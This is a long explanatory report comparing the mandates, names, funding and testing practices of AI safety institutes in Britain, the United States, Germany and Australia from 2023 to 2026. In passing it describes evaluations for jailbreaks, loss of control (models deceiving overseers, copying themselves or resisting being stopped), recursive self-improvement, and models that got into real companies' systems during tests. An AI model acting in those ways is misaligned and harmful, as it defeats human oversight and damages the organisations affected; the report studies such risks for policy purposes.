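# AI Safety Institutes: Whether Their Mandates Converge, and Why Some Dropped the Word "Safety"

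## What AI safety institutes are and what it would mean for them to converge

An AI safety institute is a government body, or a body with a government mandate, that studies and tests advanced AI. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and more than a dozen governments now have a similar body. The American one began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. By then Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the international network of these bodies had dropped "safety" too. But Germany and Australia set up institutes in 2026 with "safety" in the name.

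This could mean that governments increasingly disagree about what such a body is for, or it could mean very little, if the institutes do much the same work under different labels. The names alone are not enough to tell which is true.

### What the institutes do

Much of the institutes' work is evaluation, which means structured testing of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), the British institute had tested by May 2024 whether models could help someone carry out a cyberattack, provide expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, or act on their own over many steps in ways that people would struggle to control. It had also tested whether users could get round the models' safeguards.

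Testing a model is most useful before release, when the developer can still act on a bad result. In Britain and the United States, this pre-deployment testing has rested on voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American ones in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that government evaluators examine models before release and can return to them afterwards, partly in classified settings. Developers often provide a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, because evaluators want to measure what the model can do without them. If a model refuses every question about pathogens, a test mostly measures the refusals. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

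An institute's weak point is that companies can refuse it access. Journalists reported in 2024 that some developers had not given the British institute the access it wanted. Araujo and colleagues note that the institute denied this.

The institutes also do research, partly to improve their tests. The British institute released its testing framework, Inspect, as open-source software, and has worked on "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. Some of this research turns into guidance. In 2024 the American institute drafted advice on managing the misuse of powerful models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses it, has announced that the institute, under its newest name, has issued key practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. Such guidance can feed into technical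 standards, but an institute's drafts are not binding, and formal standards usually come from organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization.

Finally, the institutes cooperate across borders, sharing methods and sometimes results. The British institute, for example, evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the findings with its American counterpart. Governments can want quite different things from this cooperation. The current American remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

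### How they differ from regulators

Unlike a regulator, an AI safety institute generally can't order a company to do something or punish it for refusing. Australia plans to have both. In November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an AI safety regulator that would enforce legislated standards on every frontier AI company operating in the country. The plan includes a duty to notify the government rapidly of incidents and financial penalties that the government had not yet set, according to an Associated Press report, Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. Companies would also have to allow independent evaluations, according to Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), and the existing Australian AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise for assessing the models.

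A year earlier, the division of labour was less clear. When the government announced the institute in November 2025, iTnews' *Labor bets on agency to monitor AI companies* described it as partly an industry watchdog that would make companies comply with Australian law. The government gave no detail on how it would do this. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Australia To Establish AI Safety Institute* (2025) expected a milder body that would test systems, write guidance and work alongside Australia's existing regulators. The 2026 plan is closer to the law firm's description.

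Germany's institute has a "purely non-regulatory mandate" (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities remain responsible for enforcing the EU's AI Act. In practice the institute is less separate from enforcement than this suggests, because it starts out as a joint venture of the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency. The Federal Network Agency is due to become Germany's central enforcer of the AI Act, according to a BSI spokesman in Rhein-Zeitung's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*. Interest groups have asked for a clearer separation, arguing that developers will cooperate more readily with a body that has no link to their regulator.

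The EU AI Office is the exception because it enforces the law on general-purpose models, as well as evaluating them and representing the EU in the international network. Whether it counts as an AI safety institute depends on whether one classifies it by its evaluations or its enforcement powers.

### The first wave, as of 2024

In October 2024, when seven jurisdictions had a body of this sort, Araujo and colleagues identified the British, American and Japanese ones as a "first wave". All three were technical government institutions with no regulatory powers, and their mandates covered the safety of advanced AI, not AI policy in general. The study sorts their work into research, standards and cooperation, and finds that evaluation is part of all three.

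Despite their similarities, the British, American and Japanese institutes were already quite different. Britain had committed around £100 million and hired dozens of researchers. The American institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff. Japan's budget was unclear, and its institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and would adopt evaluations built by others. Only Britain had published substantial evaluation work.

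The study describes its moment well, but it is weak evidence of convergence because it covers only one date. It also groups these three together partly because they were alike and shared an origin in the British process that led to the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, so some of their resemblance comes from how the group was chosen. The study itself describes the result as a simplified snapshot.

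Early criticisms of the institutes came from opposite directions. Some researchers thought the focus on advanced models left out bias and fairness, and doubted that testing a model in isolation could show how it would behave in a hospital or a bank. Developers might also game the tests. Interest groups, especially in the United States, complained instead that a focus on safety would hold back innovation and help China. Others thought the institutes duplicated the work of standards organisations and of one another, since most were running general evaluations that had nothing to do with their own country. Critics also worried that the institutes were too close to industry. An institute that depends on companies for access has a reason to keep them happy, and a working voluntary system may weaken the demand for a compulsory one.

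Araujo and colleagues guessed that a second wave of institutes might put more weight on innovation, perhaps starting with France. The following year, the American institute added "Innovation" to its name, although it was a founding member of the first wave.

### Safety and security

Safety here concerns harm from accidents, misuse or the system itself. Security concerns protection against people who attack, steal or tamper. It is a safety failure when a diagnostic model misses a tumour, and a security failure when a foreign intelligence service copies a company's model from its servers.

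Misuse can fall under either of the two. When a criminal uses a chatbot to break into a hospital's network, the developer has a misuse problem and the hospital has an adversary. AI agents that act on their own blur the boundary further. *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (dpa-AFX) gives an example: Anthropic and OpenAI admitted that their models had got into real companies' computer systems during tests. Nobody planned those break-ins, so they look like accidents, but they would have looked exactly like attacks to anyone defending the systems.

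The governments at Bletchley used "safety" broadly enough to cover most of this. Their declaration, which Araujo and colleagues quote, puts deliberate misuse and problems of control together under "safety risks", and singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology. A body could therefore move from "safety" to "security" and keep running the same tests. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) presents the British change of name as a broadening of the mandate, which now includes AI-enabled cyber threats. But the British institute was already testing for help with cyberattacks in May 2024, under its old name, so that part of the broadening looks doubtful. Conversely, when Australia announced its safety institute, the minister responsible, Tim Ayres, spoke of keeping Australians safe from "malign uses of AI", which many people would consider a security matter.

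Some languages use one word for both safety and security, such as German *Sicherheit* and Chinese *anquan*. German officials and reporters who want to separate the two borrow the English words, but use them inconsistently. In June 2026, a report from the German news agency dpa, carried by Rhein-Zeitung, illustrated "safety" with a product that doesn't suggest a horror film to someone who asked for a children's film. An English version of the agency's news, Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*, describes safety as making sure that models do not become dangerous for humanity. By August, dpa-AFX was illustrating safety with a self-driving car that spots an obstacle too late, and had put misuse under security.

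Sources also differ on the name of Germany's institute. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* uses "safety" in its title but "AI Security Institute" in its first sentence. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, uses only "security", while Pralle and colleagues use both words. The official name is AISI Deutschland, in which "SI" stands for "Security and Safety Institute", according to dpa-AFX. Germany therefore chose both words, which removes some of the contrast with Britain.

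English readers face the same problem with Chinese documents. The references in Araujo and colleagues include English versions of two texts on AI from the same Chinese standards committee, one with "safety requirements" in its title and the other with "security specification". The translators chose between the two words, so a comparison that relied on the difference would be comparing translators' choices.

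### Five layers

Convergence means that mandates become more alike over time. Two institutes that match in a single year are merely similar, and nobody can infer convergence without at least two dates. One also has to ask what they are becoming alike *in*. The comparison here runs on five layers:

- The name, in the body's own language where that matters.
- The written remit: the tasks that a government sets in the founding or current documents.
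- The risks named. Two institutes can share the task of evaluating advanced models while one looks for help with biological weapons and the other for loss of control, meaning AI systems that act outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.
- Legal powers and resources: whether the body can compel a developer to cooperate or has to ask, and how much money, staff and computing it has.
- Testing practice: which models it tests, before or after release, with safeguards on or off, and what it publishes.

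These can change separately. In May 2026 NIST took "safety" out of the name of the industry consortium attached to the American institute and gave the consortium a new scope of measurement, innovation and adoption. One of its six task groups nonetheless deals with chemical and biological security, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST has published no record of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments, so its name and remit can be compared, but there is almost nothing to show what it does in practice.

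Whether two institutes have converged can depend on which layer is compared, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that in 2024 country A tells its AI Safety Institute to test advanced models for catastrophic risks, and country B tells its AI Standards Centre to write advice for banks and hospitals. Neither body has access to models before their release. In 2026 both governments revise the remits to ask for evaluations of frontier models for threats to national security. By then A's institute has signed agreements with four developers and tests their unreleased models with the safeguards off, while B's centre still works only with publicly available models. The two bodies' names have not changed, their written remits have converged, and their testing practices, which started out the same, have diverged.

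Institutes can converge as a group when a new one copies an existing one, even if no existing institute changes. Bitkom, the German IT industry association, wants the German institute to follow the British model as closely as possible. If it does, the group as a whole will look more British. This is different from Britain and the United States rewriting their mandates to be more alike.

### Foundings and renamings, 2023 to 2026

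Most of the dates for 2023 and 2024 below come from Araujo and colleagues. The OECD entry wrongly dates the British renaming to January 2025; a statement in the Bundestag lobby register correctly gives February. The exact day of the latest American change is hard to establish, but the new vocabulary was in place by 30 September 2026, when NIST last revised *Super intelligence*, a topic page first posted in 2017. Canada, France and South Korea also founded institutes in these years.

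| Date | Where | Step | Name from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Britain | Founding, out of the Frontier AI Taskforce | AI Safety Institute |
| November 2023 | United States | Announcement | U.S. AI Safety Institute |
| Early 2024 | European Union | Launch | AI Office |
| February 2024 | Japan | Founding | AI Safety Institute |
| May 2024 | Singapore | Designation of an existing centre as the national institute | Digital Trust Centre |
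| May 2024 | International | Agreement on a network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes |
| February 2025 | Britain | Renaming | AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | United States | First renaming | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| November 2025 | Australia | Announcement, with a start planned for early 2026 | Australian AI Safety Institute |
| December 2025 | International | Renaming of the network | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
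| June 2026 | Germany | Decision by the National Security Council | None yet |
| August 2026 | Germany | Formal announcement | AISI Deutschland |
| Autumn 2026 | United States | Second renaming | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |

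## United Kingdom: from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

Britain's institute is a good case for checking whether renaming an institute changes its work, because ministers stated its purpose in both 2023 and 2025, and it has published test results under both names.

### From taskforce to institute

The institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced in April 2023 and funded with an initial £100 million. Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, and ministers published its founding document on 2 November, according to Donelan's *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee. The taskforce's researchers became the core of the institute and continued their safety research and evaluations. The taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in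 public services and strengthening British AI, stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so the institute already had a narrower remit than the taskforce fifteen months before it was renamed.

Its mission, in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would test advanced systems, do safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. It would not regulate anyone, certify a system as safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. Ministers expected its first evaluations to cover four areas:

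- **Dual-use capabilities:** whether a model could help malicious people with cybercrime, chemistry, biology, persuasion, disinformation or acquiring weapons.
- **Societal impacts:** psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy.
- **System safety and security:** how well a model's safeguards stand up to people who try to break them.
- **Loss of control:** whether a model could deceive its overseers, copy itself or adapt to attempts to stop it, and possibly whether people could use it to build more powerful AI.

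The founding document also has a glossary, whose definitions make the later change of name look odd. It defines "AI safety" to cover harms of every kind, deliberate or accidental, and "AI security" much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft and disruption. A terrorist's use of a chatbot to make a nerve agent would therefore count as a safety problem. The institute was to work on both safety and security.

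### What the 2025 documents changed

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, announced the name "AI Security Institute" at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government published a press release the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. On 24 February, Kyle wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (Kyle, 2025), and issued a written statement (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

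| Risk | Founding document, November 2023 | Press release, 14 February 2025 | Letter and statement, 24 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Named | Named | Named |
| Cyber-attacks | Named | Named | Named |
| Fraud | Not named | Named | Named |
| Child sexual abuse | Not named | Named | Named |
| Persuasion and disinformation | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Bias and discrimination | Named | Bias excluded | Excluded |
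| Freedom of speech | Not named | Excluded | Excluded |
| Loss of control | Named | Not named | Described without the term |

All the documents cover chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks. Kyle used "security" to mean protecting the country and its citizens from people who misuse AI, which is not how the 2023 glossary used the word. Most of what he called "security" had therefore been called "safety" before.

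Fraud and child sexual abuse were new to the remit and came with a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office. One of the team's first subjects was how to stop abusers from using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. These crimes are serious but mostly not catastrophic risks in the sense of mass casualties or loss of control. If anything, the additions moved the remit slightly towards everyday policing.

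The press release also named defence and intelligence partners: the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre. This was consistent with the founding document, which had already promised that the institute would draw on the defence and national security community, though without naming any of these bodies.

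Bias is the clearest example of work the institute gave up. Kyle told Onwurah that other DSIT programmes were dealing with bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds work on discrimination in AI systems. Ruling out freedom of speech did not narrow the institute's work, because it had not been an evaluation priority.

The press release did not mention loss of control, but Kyle returned to the subject ten days later in both the letter and the statement. He cited the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. In the statement he added that the institute would be critical to dealing with such risks.

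Ministers were also inconsistent about how much they were changing. The press release called the announcement a "reset" for a "revitalised" institute, but also quoted Kyle promising that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security from the start. Kyle went further in his written statement, calling the new name a better fit for priorities the team had "always focussed on".

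Kyle's claim is hard to reconcile with the founding document on bias, because that document listed societal impacts as one of four areas. The AI Safety Institute also announced in its third progress report, in early 2024, that the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield was joining to lead its work on societal impacts. Kyle had a better case on the other risks. When the institute published its first test results in May 2024, Hogarth was already speaking of "an emphasis on national security related risks", as City AM's *UK's AI Safety Institute set to open in San Francisco* reported.

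Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The founding document had also covered open-source systems but had not stressed the country of origin.

### Narrower or broader?

Some press coverage treated the change as a narrowing of the institute's mandate. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* takes that view in its title, although the article quotes Kyle's promise that the work would stay the same. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* linked the announcement, which came days after Britain declined to sign the Paris summit declaration, to a controversy over whether the government was losing interest in AI safety. The OECD's entry, by contrast, presents the new mandate as broader.

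Describing the change as a pivot to cybersecurity leaves out biological weapons and child sexual abuse, which are also in the remit. The OECD is right that the remit gained something, but the cyber threats it mentions were not new, and it omits the removal of bias. Apart from losing that subject and gaining two kinds of crime, the remit stayed about as wide as before.

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that is often critical of the AI industry, had a different objection. In its statement, its chief AI scientist Khlaaf (2025) took the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards military and intelligence uses of frontier models. She argued that such models have their own security holes, and that adversaries could extract sensitive data from a model trained on it. She welcomed the idea that the AI Security Institute might investigate this, but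 worried that "under the banner of security" it would scrutinise the systems only superficially and in effect clear them for use before they were ready. She argued that proper evaluation has to be insulated from industry partnerships.

The government argued that AI capabilities relevant to national security had been rising for 18 months, that the public expected such a body to concentrate on the gravest risks, and that other parts of DSIT could handle fairness. The founding document adds a better argument, that only governments can run some national security tests because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. A university would struggle to test how much a chatbot helps someone make a nerve agent, though it could measure the chatbot's bias.

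None of this addresses Khlaaf's point about industry. The press release announcing the new name also announced a government partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. It quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in support. A different team, the Sovereign AI unit, was responsible for the partnership, but ministers chose to announce it together with the new name.

So far there is less evidence for Khlaaf's fear that AI systems will be cleared prematurely. The institute's founding terms bar it from declaring any system safe, and most of the findings it has published since then have been alarming. But those findings concern commercial models, and Khlaaf was writing about military use, where a bad result might never become public.

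### Whether the work changed

The institute's first published results, in May 2024, covered five publicly available models. City AM reported that some showed PhD-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, and that several completed cybersecurity challenges but struggled with harder ones. None could finish long, complex tasks without human supervision. Basic jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) worked on all five.

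The institute has kept testing for the same things under its new name, with far more capable models. In April 2026, ministers described the institute's evaluation of Mythos, a new Anthropic model, in their *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*. The institute had found Mythos substantially better at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. It estimated that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, down from an earlier figure of eight.

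In December 2026 the institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber test yet. The test simulates the computer network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research, and the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing it. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, breached the network, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in just over five hours without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that this run cost $50 and that the testers had planned to use Zero Energy for several months.

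The simulated company had no human defenders and the models ran without their usual safeguards, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary customer could do this to a well-defended firm. But the institute called its findings a floor, because the models had carried out original security research of a kind it had not seen before.

Cyber testing fits the name "AI Security Institute", so a cyber test doesn't show whether the institute kept the rest of its remit. Its website lists alignment and control among the problems it works on, and most researchers would class both as AI safety. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and control research tries to keep a system from doing damage even if alignment has failed.

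The website also features a large study of how conversational AI persuades people, which the institute published in *Science*. Persuasion appeared under both dual-use capabilities and societal impacts in 2023, but the 2025 documents didn't mention it, so this part of the old programme continued unannounced. In another study, which compares the cyber capabilities of open and closed models, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind the closed frontier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Both models come from Chinese developers, so the study is an example of the cross-border testing that Kyle had asked for.

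There is strong evidence that the institute is concerned about loss of control. In March 2026 the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that many experts took the possibility seriously and that the institute was researching it (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Eight months later the institute's two directors wrote to the prime minister almost entirely about loss of control, judging by the passages that became public. They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", and that nobody had reliable evidence the techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

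The directors thought that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The founding document had proposed tracking almost the same thing in 2023, so this line of work continued after the change of name.

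The AI Security Institute's official government page now gives its mission as equipping governments "with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and adds that the institute develops and tests mitigations. This is a little more practical than the earlier aim of minimising surprise, but nothing in it is specific to security. The opening line of the institute's own website still refers to making AI "safe, secure and beneficial".

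Published work is imperfect evidence because it doesn't show how the institute divides its staff and money. Alignment could have a smaller share than in 2024 and still appear prominent on the institute's website. But the institute has grown from 23 technical researchers in early 2024 to more than 100 technical staff now, so a smaller share could still mean more alignment work. Kyle's promise that the work wouldn't change was therefore roughly right, except on bias and the new criminal misuse team.

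### Money, leadership and a new department

The institute received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has about £66 million a year, according to a column in Mint. The £240 million probably covers several years, since it is about three and a half times the annual figure. In 2023 ministers had promised to keep annual funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, if the institute could show it still needed the money.

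In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million. That is nearly two years' budget at the current rate, though it is unclear how many years the money has to cover. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, gives the sum in euros, but this must be a mistake, because the article's dollar conversion only works for pounds, and both Eastern Eye and techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) give the sum in pounds. techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, had lobbied for the increase. Its support for funding the people who test the industry could mean that companies respect their expertise or that companies find their testing undemanding.

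The same package put more money into new bodies than into the institute. It included £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million is for an AI Biosecurity Lab, and £130 million for two cyber-defence projects. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models in the biosecurity work. The lab's remit is still vague and could overlap with the institute's work on biological weapons.

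Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, broke up DSIT that month and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* sets out the move. The institute's website still describes it as part of DSIT.

The move put the institute closer to the prime minister, Burnham, and he has made use of it. He cited the directors' letter before a parliamentary committee on 30 November, the day after it was dated, and called for a G20 agreement on AI in 2027. According to TRT Haber, he had also seen the Zero Energy results before they became public.

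Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as the institute's directors. Jade Leung, who helped establish the institute, stepped down as its chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of the institute and security advisor to the new AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). That taskforce steers the government's overall AI strategy and is unrelated to the similarly named one of 2023.

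The institute's tasks are still growing. In his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) gave it a significant role in shaping technical standards. A minister told Parliament that it has also coordinated the international network of institutes since December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

### Access to American models

Most of the developers whose models the institute wants to test are American, and it can't compel any of them to cooperate. In July 2025 a parliamentarian asked whether ministers would give the institute statutory powers. Clark (2025) replied for the government in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that a power to demand models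 would need new legislation.

For its first two years, the institute could rely on goodwill for partnerships and early access to models. The United States was among the countries that agreed to partner with it at its launch, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. In April 2024 the two governments agreed to test models together, and late that year their institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The tests covered biology, cyber-attacks and software development. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to get Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. The minister cited this early access as evidence that the government took AI security seriously, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

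By September the institute had missed one model, Mythos 5.1. De Zoete confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not provided it, on the grounds that only a set of American organisations had access. He added that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Politico then reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers until the American government had reviewed them. It cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.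 The administration official said that the White House wanted to secure American systems first, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model.

A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House immediately replied. In its public statement, the British government neither confirmed nor denied the request, but said the institute was still working closely with the American government and both companies.

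The request very likely happened, since people in both governments described it, but the public evidence rests on two or three anonymous sources. Its effects are less clear. Mint's article treats the absence of Mythos 5.1 as a sign that Anthropic was complying, and a private request made before Politico's report would explain the absence. But the reason Anthropic gave was that nobody outside the United States had the model, which would have excluded the institute even without the request. Bloomberg had also reported that the American government blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so more than one restriction could have been responsible.

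On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", in a statement quoted by The Indian Express.

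That confirmation was limited, because Gemini 4 Argon is Google's model and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan didn't list the other models under test, and ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes him on working with the American government "to retain access", wording that lets him avoid admitting that any access had been lost.

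Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. Politico's report on 24 September and the Telegraph's on 11 October are also 17 days apart, so the figure is probably how long the dispute was in the news. If the White House made its request before Politico heard of it, the restriction lasted longer.

The best evidence that OpenAI's models are available again came with the Zero Energy results in December. OpenAI said that the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company released only about two weeks before the results appeared. It is less clear whether Anthropic's models are available again, because neither Narayan's statement nor the December results mention Mythos 5.1.

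Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take early access for granted. They want it to rely less on pre-release testing by helping to build a British industry of independent AI testers and by researching neglected problems, such as how to identify and trace AI agents. They acknowledge that helping to build the industry would require a political decision to widen the institute's mandate. Narayan was confident that testing would continue but cautious about how long. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology," he said, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

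## United States, 2023 to 2025: from safety institute to standards centre

The United States announced its AI Safety Institute in the same week as Britain, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was attending the Bletchley Park summit. A few days earlier, President Joe Biden had signed his main order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which required the Commerce Department, through NIST, to write guidelines for safe and secure AI. The section with these instructions doesn't mention an institute, but Raimondo's department set one up to help carry them out.

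### A mandate without a law

Biden wanted guidelines on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. He also wanted testing environments and benchmarks for harmful capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The U.S. Department of Commerce's founding announcement, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), added standards for authenticating AI-generated content and a promise to coordinate with similar institutes in allied countries.

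Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as the first director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. In May 2024 Raimondo released a strategic vision for the institute, based on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science, according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The institute's goals, none of which mentioned a particular risk, were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good safety practices, and support the organisations working on AI safety.

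Congress had not passed a law establishing the institute. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who chaired the House AI task force, tried with colleagues to do so through a spending bill in 2024. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* reports that he promised in February 2025 to reintroduce legislation. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, complained in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* that the institute's $10 million for 2024 was less than any comparable government had announced. The missing law mattered more in the end than the small budget, because the institute's mandate came entirely from a president and a commerce secretary, and their successors could rewrite it without a vote.

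The institute had no power over developers either. Under the agreements of August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI would give it access to major new models before and after release. In return, it would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding.

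The institute worked alongside a compulsory reporting system. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence, to make companies report to the government on their most powerful models. Until officials set a better threshold, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers had to hand over the results of their red-team tests. Once NIST had written its guidance on red-teaming, the reports were to cover tests based on it, so the voluntary guidance would shape what companies had to disclose.

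### The risks it was told to test for

A national security memorandum that Biden issued on 24 October 2024, a year after the institute's founding, gave the fullest statement of its remit. Axios' *White House lays out AI national security guidance* (2024) calls the memorandum the institute's "formal charter". AGORA's database of AI policy documents includes the text as *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024).

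Biden made the institute the government's main point of contact with private AI developers. It would lead voluntary, unclassified safety tests of frontier models before their release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". He assigned nuclear risk to the Energy Department, and other agencies would run classified tests in their own fields. The institute's tests would also address privacy, discrimination, bias and freedom of expression, though only "as appropriate".

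The Center for AI Policy notes that the institute had 180 days to test at least two frontier models. According to the law firm Fenwick's summary, *White House Issues Memorandum on Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness* (2024), the tests were to include checking whether a model could carry out malicious behaviour on its own.

System autonomy is close to loss of control but not identical to it. A model that can work unsupervised for a week is autonomous, and it becomes a control problem if nobody can stop it. Biden's 2023 order came closer to describing loss of control. It defined the models that the government should worry about partly by their ability to evade "human control or oversight" through deception. Until NIST's guidance was ready, the order also required companies to report any tests of whether a model could replicate itself. Loss of control was therefore among the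 risks behind the institute's work from the start, although officials didn't use that term and gave it much less space than weapons and cyber-attacks.

The institute's public testing did not go this far. In its joint tests with Britain, the software development tasks came closest to testing autonomy.

### January to May 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to a note to the U.S. Code that CustomsMobile reproduces. In a later order, published on 31 January (Federal Register, 2025), he told his advisers to review everything the government had done under Biden's. That included the October memorandum, the institute's charter, because Biden had issued it to fulfil an instruction in the revoked order.

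The revocation removed the basis for the compulsory reports. It didn't automatically end the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which were voluntary memoranda between the companies and the institute that the companies could easily leave.

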